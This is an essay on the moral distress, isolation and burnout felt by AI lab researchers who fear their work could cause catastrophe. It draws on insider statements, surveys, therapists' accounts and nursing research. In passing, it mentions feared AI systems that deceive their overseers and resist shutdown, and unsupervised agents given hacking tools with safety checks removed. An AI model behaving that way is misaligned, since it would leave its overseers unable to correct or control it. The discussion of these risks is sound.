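# Psychological Strain Among Technologists Who Believe Their Work Risks Catastrophe

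## Who these technologists are and what they believe

Some of the engineers and researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone, but continue to build it, often alongside colleagues who believe the same. AI laboratories are the main present-day case of this conflict. Earlier, scientists who worked on nuclear weapons and engineers who worked on the space shuttle Challenger faced related conflicts between what they feared and what their jobs required.

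The strain on these technologists has three parts. Moral distress is the strain of believing an act is right while constraints seem to prevent it. Isolation is the loneliness of having a fear that is hard to discuss at work or explain at home. Inability to act is the sense that nothing one person does, whether protesting, resigning or working harder on safety, will change what happens.

The strain depends on sincere belief, whether or not the belief is correct. A researcher who expects a catastrophe can lose sleep over it even if it is impossible, while someone who exaggerates the danger for effect has no such reason to lose sleep.

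### Frontier labs and the work inside them

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train a model by running a very large program on text, computer code and other data, and adjusting the program until it can converse, write software or carry out long tasks alone.

Technical staff do roughly two kinds of work. Capability work makes models able to do more, for instance through better training methods. Safety work tries to keep models from doing harm. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and alignment research, which aims to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Staff also have different dangers in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, AI systems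 that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Capability work and safety work are harder to separate than the job titles suggest. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between the two, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Both companies also hope that powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Technologists who accept this reasoning can regard capability work as a contribution to safety, while those who doubt it may suspect that good safety work mostly helps a lab release its next model sooner.

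Fear of the technology can be a reason to join an AI company. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to work on its safety oversight. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and reports that he joined to reduce it. Anthropic's staff apply similar reasoning to their whole company, according to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He said publicly that they understand the danger but race to get there first because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. Nobody seems to have counted how many people took their jobs for such reasons.

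### What insiders have said

Coxon's resignation prompted two of his former colleagues to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Taken literally, a 10% chance of killing some eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives.

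In the same post, Hubinger called the risk from present models low, according to Gaydio, a British radio station. He worried that AI would soon help to build a smarter version of itself, and that this was happening faster than expected. On his account, an engineer can go to work each day on a model that is useful and fairly safe while believing that it will lead to a later one that might kill everyone.

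Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

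Other insiders have given their own estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and developers do not slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Averaging these numbers makes little sense because they refer to different outcomes, periods and conditions.

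Such statements may not represent the views of everyone else in the industry. Marks and Coxon both wrote about AI developers as a group, but Coxon also complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that the fear is not industry-wide. Axios had talked with dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them increasingly alarmed. The broadest evidence of concern is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing it.

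The signatures show that concern extends well beyond one profession at one company. They do not show how many signers expect mass death, since the text never mentions extinction and a person could sign out of worry about cyberattacks or out of prudence. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all signed, which fits Marks's claim about seniority but does not settle it, because organisers of any open letter pursue famous names first.

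No representative survey of frontier-lab staff appears to exist. Claims about what "most people at the labs" believe are therefore extrapolated from volunteers, who can differ enormously from people who do not volunteer an opinion on this subject. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event began, and lists self-selection among the likely reasons for so high a figure.

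### Surveys of AI researchers

The closest substitute is a series of surveys of people who publish AI research, many of them at universities. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. In one version of a question, it asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

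Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", almost nobody dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction, and researchers in industry and in academia each gave a median risk estimate of at least 5%. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

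That result shows that the headline figure did not come from a few activists. It also suggests that many of the answers behind the 5% are not beliefs that would cause strain. A researcher who can barely remember thinking about the subject and writes "5" on a questionnaire is guessing. Hubinger, who thinks about the subject for a living, gives a figure at least twice as high.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not among the ten most common concerns, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks than benefits. AI Impacts, which has an interest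 in defending its own survey, points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. But the two surveys' findings are compatible anyway, because a person can put a 5% chance on human extinction when asked for a number and still name misinformation or job losses when asked what worries them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which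 more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This suggests that unease has spread well beyond campaigners, although people can want to slow down for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

### Whether the fear is well founded, and whether it is sincere

Many informed people think the fear is mistaken. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the labs are afraid of a narrow class of system, in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. These systems are given hacking tools, stripped of safety checks and left to run for days without supervision. Newport thinks companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. He expects such systems to do serious damage but doesn't believe they can become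 superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven and too limited. AI's advances in mathematics during 2026 are evidence against his claim that those abilities are too limited, but they don't affect his point that companies choose to build the unsupervised kind.

Newport attributes the labs' behaviour to an ideology of technological salvation, in which a superintelligent machine will either heal the world or destroy it. Newport judges the labs harshly but does not accuse them of lying. If Newport is right, the people in the labs hold a false belief with near-religious conviction and would feel the full strain of it.

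Other critics object to the field's priorities. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* attended NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and found prominent figures absorbed in imagined disasters while overlooking fake videos and the harm chatbots were doing to some users' mental health. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* recounts Reisner's report and a speech at NeurIPS by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who complained of hearing only about mass unemployment and human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* adds discrimination, privacy and labour rights to the list of neglected problems, and reports objections to how AI Impacts framed its questions. The complaint about priorities has force as an argument about policy, but it has little bearing on whether the researchers' fear is real, and Reisner's account of an obsessed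 research culture suggests that it is.

Critics who dismiss the warnings as marketing question whether they are sincere. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would burden smaller competitors. The timing in September 2026 invited suspicion because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Others had raised the same alarm when they left, well before any share sale. Fortune (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, and Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a complaint about its neglect of safety. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the person who makes it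 is sincere, but weaker evidence about colleagues who stayed and kept their shares. It also leaves open whether companies find sincere fear useful for publicity.

People may also give these numbers without quite meaning them, a less flattering explanation than either terror or salesmanship. Researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". According to Axios, a figure of 10% inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, written by people who take the danger very seriously, compares trading such numbers in Silicon Valley to swapping baseball cards. A lab probably contains some people who are frightened, some who repeat a figure their friends use, and some who think the subject is overblown, and their public statements can sound much alike.

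### Many worried people, and a worry that all know they share

If eight of the ten engineers on a team privately fear what they are building, and each takes the others' silence for calm, all eight will feel like the odd one out and expect to stand alone if they object. If the eight then voice their fear in the same meeting, nobody's opinion of the technology has changed, but each knows that the others are worried and that all of them now know this. They could then make together an objection that had seemed like a career risk for one person.

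Coxon described conditions closer to those of the silent team. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had this gap in mind when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, said that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, an obstacle that remains even when everyone's worry is in the open.

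## How common the strain is and what form it takes

There appears to be no survey of psychological strain among technical staff at frontier labs. The evidence comes from groups around them, mainly people who work to prevent catastrophes, clients of a few psychotherapists, and government researchers who test the labs' models. It shows fairly clearly that many of these people struggle but keep working. It is much less clear how many do, or how much of their strain comes from fear of catastrophe.

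### People who work to prevent catastrophes

Most of the available numbers come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, and his team. Greenberg presented the results in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers working on large global problems. The respondents worked on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future), AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. The number who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, puts the overall number at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

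Respondents picked the difficulties they faced from a list, and the median person picked six. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68%. Imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, came next at 60%, followed by burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) and fear of death, whether their own or other people's (22%). About half (52%) said that such difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

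Very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. This puzzled Rodriguez, because people thinking of leaving their jobs over psychological difficulties might be expected to show signs of one or the other. Greenberg answered that the two diagnoses describe particular patterns, and that a person can suffer a good deal without fitting either. One respondent, for example, wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Another had swung between frantic overwork and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

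The percentages are rough. With 80 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety could easily rank in a different order in a second survey. The sample was not random, either. People who are struggling have more reason to respond, which would raise the figures, but people who had left the field because of the strain were less likely to receive the survey, which would lower them. Offering a list also affects the answers. While 22% picked fear of death from the list, only about 9% mentioned it when describing their challenges in their own words.

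The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI labs. The percentages combine campaigners against factory farming, who are distressed by suffering that is happening now, with AI safety researchers, who fear something that may never happen. Greenberg's team also did not specifically sample frontier-lab engineers. Since the respondents work on reducing some harm, their guilt is probably mostly about doing too little. An engineer who thinks her own work adds to the danger might feel guilty about taking part at all, which is closer to moral distress. The 56% figure doesn't measure how common that feeling is.

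The work improved some people's mental health. A couple of respondents complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for an improvement. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the risks had largely resolved it. Others said that their anxiety fell once they started doing something concrete, however small. Rodriguez recalled feeling a kind of high when she first came to believe in these risks, because she had learned something important and had a chance to help. Therapists told her that this was common.

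Two people with the same estimate of the danger may feel very differently about it, depending on whether they think their work helps. Lab employees who believe that building powerful models contributes to safety may get the same relief from their work as someone at a campaigning charity. If so, many people at a lab could expect a catastrophe while relatively few are distressed by it.

### What therapists see

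Before the episode, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and they described a typical course. After the early excitement, some clients feel a constant low-grade sense of emergency. They check the news and social media compulsively and feel that they are not allowed to slow down. Over time this can become burnout, often with cycles of intense work and collapse. Some clients become hopeless as they realise that the problem is harder than they had thought. Greenberg's figures are compatible with this account but can't confirm it, because his team questioned each person only once and testing it would require following the same people for years.

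*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (Ivanov, 2023) gives a more detailed description. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, presents each of six patterns through a short case about a person referred to by first name.

Two of the cases are about living with an uncertain and possibly short future. Alex, a machine learning engineer at a company that tries to slow ageing, believes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) will either destroy humanity or solve ageing by itself. His job seems pointless to him either way, so he quits, and he starts to wonder whether to bother exercising, investing or flossing. Bella is anxious because nobody knows how to make such a system safe or how much time is left. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious and leaves her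 feeling that even a professional does not understand her.

Two others are about having concerns that other people don't share. Chang studies the inner workings of models at an AI lab, far from the cities where most safety researchers live. He has nobody nearby to talk to about his work, and when he raises it at his aunt's birthday party, his family are only mildly curious. Francesca, a computer scientist at a university, finds the arguments for extinction risk convincing but sees that many leading scientists do not, and wonders whether she is overreacting.

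The remaining two could come from almost any competitive profession. Dmitry, an undergraduate, works on or thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can no longer work on it. Ezra, a recent graduate, is so intimidated by the talent in the field that he hardly dares to apply for jobs. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he takes a job outside AI safety to pay his bills.

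A reader who had no involvement in AI safety commented that all six patterns applied to them, and asked whether Ivanov really meant that the patterns were specific to the field. Ivanov answered that they were not unique to it but were much more frequent among his AI safety clients than among his other clients. His testimony is useful because he sees both groups, but he gives no counts. The difference may also partly reflect who chooses him as a therapist. A therapist known for treating people who worry about AI will tend to attract people whose troubles involve AI, while AI safety workers with other problems, such as marital trouble or a phobia, may go to someone else.

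Chang is the only one of the six who works at an AI lab, and his complaint is loneliness. None of the six fears that their own work will help cause a catastrophe. People with this fear may rarely see a therapist who specialises in AI safety, or they may talk mostly about other things when they do. There may also be few such people.

People outside the field can feel the strain too. Another reader of Ivanov's article had learned how serious the danger might be only after their second child was born. They could not stop feeling responsible for what the children might suffer, though they knew this was irrational, and they saw nothing they could do about it. Being unable to act can evidently be painful for people with no connection to the technology, so the distress of people in the labs need not come from anything specific to lab work.

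### Sick leave in AI organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI companies' advanced models. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported in "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society" that several AISI employees had taken leave for mental health reasons or received professional counselling. According to *"Are We Making a Monster?"* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), a Korean account of the report, four people familiar with the matter pointed to intense testing before new models were released and to the pace of the technology, which was spreading faster than expected and becoming sharply more capable.

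This report is the most direct evidence that people who work with frontier models become unwell in ways that colleagues connect with AI, but it covers only a handful of cases. "Several" people on leave might be alarming in a team of twenty but not in an organisation of several hundred, since some people in any large workplace are off sick with stress at any time. The report also appeared in the month Coxon resigned, when the fears of AI staff were already in the news.

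The two causes that the four people named are also hard to separate. Testers work long hours before a release because a new model might be dangerous and the company wants to launch it soon. If a tester then breaks down, the tester and a doctor could reasonably disagree about whether to blame the hours or the possible danger. AISI's staff also differ from lab engineers in that they search for dangerous behaviour in models other people have built, so they may see more frightening results but have less reason to feel responsible for them.

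Some well-known departures from AI companies look more like cases of illness or exhaustion than of fear about what AI might do. ITHome's *Behind the AI Race, Workers' Health Becomes the New Cost* (2026) recounts a July 2026 Business Insider report on senior people who stepped back for health reasons. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab and formerly of OpenAI, said she left her post because of prolonged stress and poor health. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and told colleagues she could no longer keep up with a start-up's pace. Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, who each have a diagnosed physical illness, moved to advisory roles. In ITHome's account, none of the three mentions fear of what AI might do.

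### The case for ordinary job stress

These departures fit a broader objection that long hours, fierce competition and insecure jobs make people miserable in many professions, and may do the same in AI even without fear of catastrophe. Zsolt Kelly Bene made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read. Bene, who does not work in the field, compared Greenberg's results with figures for early-career academics, found with the help of an AI chatbot. The figures come from several separate studies, including surveys by the journal Nature of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD).

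| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
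| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% of postdocs reported symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Considered leaving | 45% (or cutting back) | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

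The figures in the two columns are similar, but they come from different questions. The higher anxiety figure for Greenberg's respondents means little, because ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting the threshold for clinically significant symptoms. Academics may have higher rates of clinical problems. The 17% and 24% come from a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) covering 15,626 PhD students, whereas Greenberg found very few respondents with either disorder. The figure for leaving is also higher among academics, even though it excludes people who only thought of cutting back.

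Bene did not deny that fear of catastrophe plays some part. But people who work on a grave problem have a motive to overrate that part, because it is more flattering to attribute their strain to the fate of humanity than to a bad manager and a short contract. The survey offers some support for this. Fear of death and hopelessness, the difficulties most obviously connected with catastrophe, were among the less common ones, while trouble switching off and imposter syndrome are also familiar in workplaces where people don't fear catastrophe.

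Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same table, arguing that academia has poor pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as unhappy without those problems, the argument went, something else must be making them unhappy, most obviously the subject of their work.

Bene replied that much of AI safety work is insecure. By one estimate, dedicated AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only weeks or months. Of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, more than a fifth had done more than one. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, traced 18 participants five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research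 and three were unemployed. Nobody seems to know what share of people pursuing AI safety careers have stable jobs, but the field has many of the conditions that make young academics unhappy.

This explanation works well for people trying to enter the field, such as Ivanov's Ezra, but less well for engineers with salaried jobs and valuable shares at a frontier lab. For them, the ordinary explanation has to be overwork and competition, as in Weng's case.

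Belief in the danger may cause the long hours and weak boundaries that the ordinary explanation tends to treat as unrelated to it. The respondent who could never feel that the day's work was enough had trouble resting because the stakes seemed unlimited. Greenberg suspects that people in a community that values hard work may also compete for admiration by outworking each other. An outsider couldn't tell which motive was driving someone, and the person may not be sure either. Rodriguez admitted that while she thinks of her own overwork as doing good, part of her wants to be admired.

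### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

A better test would compare people who do the same job but disagree about the danger. Researchers could anonymously survey several hundred engineers at the same lab, using standard scales for burnout, anxiety and depression, and asking about hours, seniority, job security and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose 60% of those who put the chance at 10% or more were burnt out. Fear would look like a major cause if the rate were 30% among engineers with similar jobs who dismiss the danger, but it would explain very little if their rate were also about 60%.

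Even the second result would leave doubts, because anxious people may give higher estimates of danger. Greenberg says his mind has always looked for what could go wrong, and someone like that might worry about lawsuits if he worked at a law firm instead. Researchers could reduce this problem by following the same people over time to see whether their strain rises after their estimate does. They should also report the comparison both with and without adjusting for working hours. If fear makes people work longer and the long hours exhaust them, comparing only people who work equal hours would hide part of the harm that fear does.

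Climate scientists are another possible comparison group. Many of them also expect grave harm from what they study, and those at universities have much the same careers as other academics. If they were clearly more distressed than, say, chemists of the same age and rank, that would be evidence that a frightening subject adds to the usual pressures of research. *Knowing too much alone*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, likens AI safety workers to climate scientists whose distress grows as the evidence accumulates, and who know few people who can listen without dismissing or magnifying their fear. The comparison is plausible, but its author admits to reasoning by analogy and knows of no study of this pattern in AI safety.

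None of these comparisons would isolate the conflict specific to people who build what they fear. To do that, researchers would have to compare employees of the same lab who give similar estimates of the danger but differ on whether their own work reduces it or makes it worse. Greater strain among those who think their work makes it worse would be hard to attribute to the hours, the contracts or the frightening subject, because both groups share these.

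## Moral distress when the right act seems blocked

Research on conflicts of this kind began in nursing. *What is 'moral distress'?* (Morley, Ives and colleagues, 2017) recounts how nurses told the philosopher Andrew Jameton about "dilemmas" at work in which they had already decided what was right but could not do it. In 1984 Jameton named this moral distress, which arises when a person "knows the right thing to do" but institutional constraints make doing it nearly impossible.

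Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, illustrate the difference between a dilemma and moral distress with two nursing-home residents. One is a 92-year-old man with advanced Alzheimer's disease who can no longer swallow food properly. His family wants him to have a feeding tube, but the staff think it would distress him. This is a dilemma because both positions are defensible and have serious drawbacks. The other resident, Mr Jones, is 82, has dementia, and kicks and punches staff, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are confident that he needs a moderate dose of sedative. His wife refuses it because she worries about side effects, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, don't grasp how serious the problem is.

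### How one episode makes the next one worse

Mr Jones's nurses make a moral judgement that he needs medication, but constraints keep them from acting on it. Some are external, such as the doctors' power to prescribe, poor communication between shifts and specialists, or an administration that ignores complaints. Others are internal, such as self-doubt, dislike of conflict or fear of losing their jobs. The nurses go on caring for him while he is unsedated, which they think is wrong and which puts both him and them at some risk.

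Anyone punched by a patient will be frightened and angry. Epstein and Delgado say that moral distress also threatens a person's moral integrity, the sense that their actions fit their values. Nurses who feel moral distress often keep it to themselves because admitting powerlessness is embarrassing. Some equally conscientious colleagues may feel no distress over the same patient.

In 1993 Jameton divided moral distress into two phases, initial and reactive. *Moral distress*, a study of staff in dementia care, quotes his description of initial distress as the frustration, anger and anxiety people feel when they face obstacles and conflicts over values. Reactive distress comes later, when they have not acted on those feelings. Researchers now call the distress that lingers moral residue. For example, if Mr Jones has a stroke and goes to hospital, his nurses' distress drops sharply, but they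 still remember that nobody listened to them.

In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that moral residue, the distress that remains after an episode ends, builds up over time. They called this the crescendo effect. Suppose that a nurse's distress rises from 0 to 6 during one episode and settles at 2 afterward. A similar episode a year later starts from 2, rises to 8 and settles at 4. The model's two crescendos are the rise in distress within each episode and the slower rise in the level that remains afterward. Similar problems tend to recur in the same workplace, and each reminds the nurse of having been powerless before.

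If the model is right, people with longer careers should be more distressed. Epstein and Delgado cite two studies that found this and one that did not. These mixed results give the model little support, but they don't refute it, since the most distressed nurses may quit early and so be missing from samples of experienced staff. Following the same nurses for years would be a better test.

Epstein and Hamric expected people with accumulated moral residue to go numb and stop noticing moral problems, object more forcefully, or burn out and perhaps leave. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a paper on the clinical workforce, points out that this research has followed individuals and rarely examined the effects on the workforce as a whole. If the most troubled people leave or go numb, an organisation could become calmer while its practices stay the same.

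### Putting a number on it

Researchers in healthcare now often use the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP). It derives from a 32-item scale for intensive care nurses, which Hamric and colleagues shortened to 21 items. According to *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version*, Epstein and colleagues then deleted three items, merged four into two and added eleven, for a total of 27. The new items cover problems in teams and organisations, which the older scales had neglected.

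*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* describes a way to score moral distress. Respondents rate each of 27 situations from 0 to 4 for how often it occurs, and again from 0 to 4 for how much it distresses them. Researchers multiply the two ratings to give each situation a score from 0 to 16, then add these scores for a total between 0 and 432.

Suppose a nurse often (3) gives treatment that she thinks is futile and finds it very distressing (4). That item scores 3 × 4 = 12. Her ward is always short of staff (4), which bothers her moderately (2), so that item scores 8. Once in a while (1) she hears a doctor give a family false hope, which she finds very distressing (4), so that item scores 4. If she gives every other item a zero, her total is 12 + 8 + 4 = 24.

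Multiplying frequency by distress makes sense for troubles that recur, but it gives a rare, very distressing situation (1 × 4) the same score as a constant, barely distressing one (4 × 1). Such a scale would probably underrate the distress of an engineer who faces one dreadful launch decision a year. A combined score can also hide a change. *Hard then, harder now* followed 45 trainee doctors from before the COVID-19 pandemic into its first year. Their average moral distress score did not rise significantly, but the average intensity of their distress did, from 62.2 to 68.3.

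Several studies have linked high moral distress scores to wanting to leave. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* surveyed 45 cancer surgeons, whose median score was 61. Eight had considered leaving an earlier post because of moral distress, three had left one, and four were thinking of leaving their current post. Surgeons who had considered leaving either an earlier post or their current one had significantly higher scores. However, the comparison is based on only a few people. The survey also asked specifically about leaving because of moral distress, so some link was almost bound to appear.

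In a larger study, *The effects of moral distress on burnout and mental well-being*, Popucza and Eriksson (2025) surveyed 1,318 healthcare and care workers in Sweden. Those with more moral distress were more exhausted and more detached from their work, and people who were exhausted and detached had lower well-being. The link between moral distress and exhaustion was weaker among people with more control over their jobs, which fits the idea that the harm comes from powerlessness. Supportive colleagues made no difference to the link. Because the study surveyed workers only once, it can't show that the distress came before the exhaustion.

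### Moral injury, guilt and burnout

The psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues published the best-known clinical account of moral injury in 2009, in work on war veterans. *The Swedish moral injury symptoms scale–health professional* describes moral injury as longer-lasting than moral distress, although distress that builds up can turn into it. People with a moral injury feel that they broke their own moral code through something they did, failed to do or witnessed, or that someone in authority whom they trusted betrayed them. Guilt, shame and self-condemnation are typical.

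A person can suffer moral injury even if they learn only afterwards that what they did was wrong. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of people organising workers in the computing industry, includes a data worker who later realised that the data they had labelled might have helped to train AI-based weapons. The worker said nobody had asked whether it was okay "if I helped program something that would kill people". Jameton's definition of moral distress doesn't apply, because the worker didn't judge the work wrong while doing it. Discovering this afterwards is much closer to moral injury.

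Guilt is a feeling about something one did or left undone. Unlike moral distress, it can occur when nothing prevents the right act, as when someone tells a lie for convenience. People often deal with guilt by apologising or making amends. That is difficult for an engineer who fears a catastrophe, because the harm has not happened and everyone is a possible victim.

Someone who processes insurance forms for twelve hours a day can burn out without doing anything they think is wrong. But Tech Policy Press' *Moral injury in the trust and safety profession*, a commentary on technology company staff who deal with abuse and harmful content, argues that their burnout, grief and depression are probably signs of a deeper moral injury. If so, an employer who measured only burnout would miss the moral injury and might just offer time off.

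Studies of moral distress mostly find burnout and a wish to leave, while studies of moral injury also find alcohol misuse, social withdrawal, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Nearly all of this evidence comes from soldiers and health workers, who can usually look back on a particular event. Nobody would be left to look back on human extinction, so if engineers suffer moral injury over the risk of it, the cause must be something that has already happened, such as their own part in a launch or an employer's broken promise about safety.

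### Whether certainty and constraint are necessary

Jameton's definition requires a person to have made up their mind about what is right. Many researchers think this is too strict. Carina Fourie argued that people can feel moral distress because they don't know what is right, and other researchers found that health workers' accounts were consistent with this. *Framing the Issues* reports that Sofia Kälvemark and colleagues interviewed nurses, doctors and pharmacists who had to choose between following the rules and following their conscience, and who were distressed even though they acted on their choice.

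Morley and colleagues closely analyzed 34 papers, selected from 152, and found 20 key definitions of moral distress. They concluded that it needs only a "moral event", psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them. In a later study, *What is ‘moral distress’ in nursing?*, critical care nurses described distress from feeling uncertain, conflicted and torn. Fourie argues that in such cases the people in the nurse's way may sincerely disagree with her about what is right, rather than be obstructing her unfairly.

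*Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* defends a broad definition against the objection that it loses the specific meaning Jameton gave the term, arguing that a technical term deserves protection only as long as it remains useful. A stronger objection is that constraint really is the cause of moral distress, as decades of surveys seem to show. But researchers could hardly have found any other cause with the older scales, which covered only situations in which something had prevented respondents from doing what they thought right.

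The broad definition has a weakness too, since it might cover almost any upset about a moral subject, depending on what counts as a "moral event." According to *Causes of moral distress among midwives*, in 2017 Jameton acknowledged significant questions about his own definition, including whether a person must know what is right or merely have an opinion about it.

The distinction matters in practice even if both states count as moral distress. An engineer who doesn't know whether a launch is safe needs better evidence or someone to think it through with. If she is sure the launch should wait, she needs a way to delay it, and more discussion of the ethics may only make her angrier.

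### An engineer and a training run

Suppose a frontier lab plans to start training a new model on Monday, using thousands of computer chips for several months. An engineer who helps keep the chips running thinks the lab should wait, because colleagues have not finished testing the previous model for dangerous abilities. She thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that this training run will lead to everyone's death.

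An engineer can be almost certain that nothing terrible will happen and still be sure about what is right. Similarly, someone can be certain that it is wrong to point a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pull the trigger, even though the stranger will probably survive. Jameton's definition of moral distress requires certainty about the act, not about the harm, so an engineer who fears an improbable disaster can meet it.

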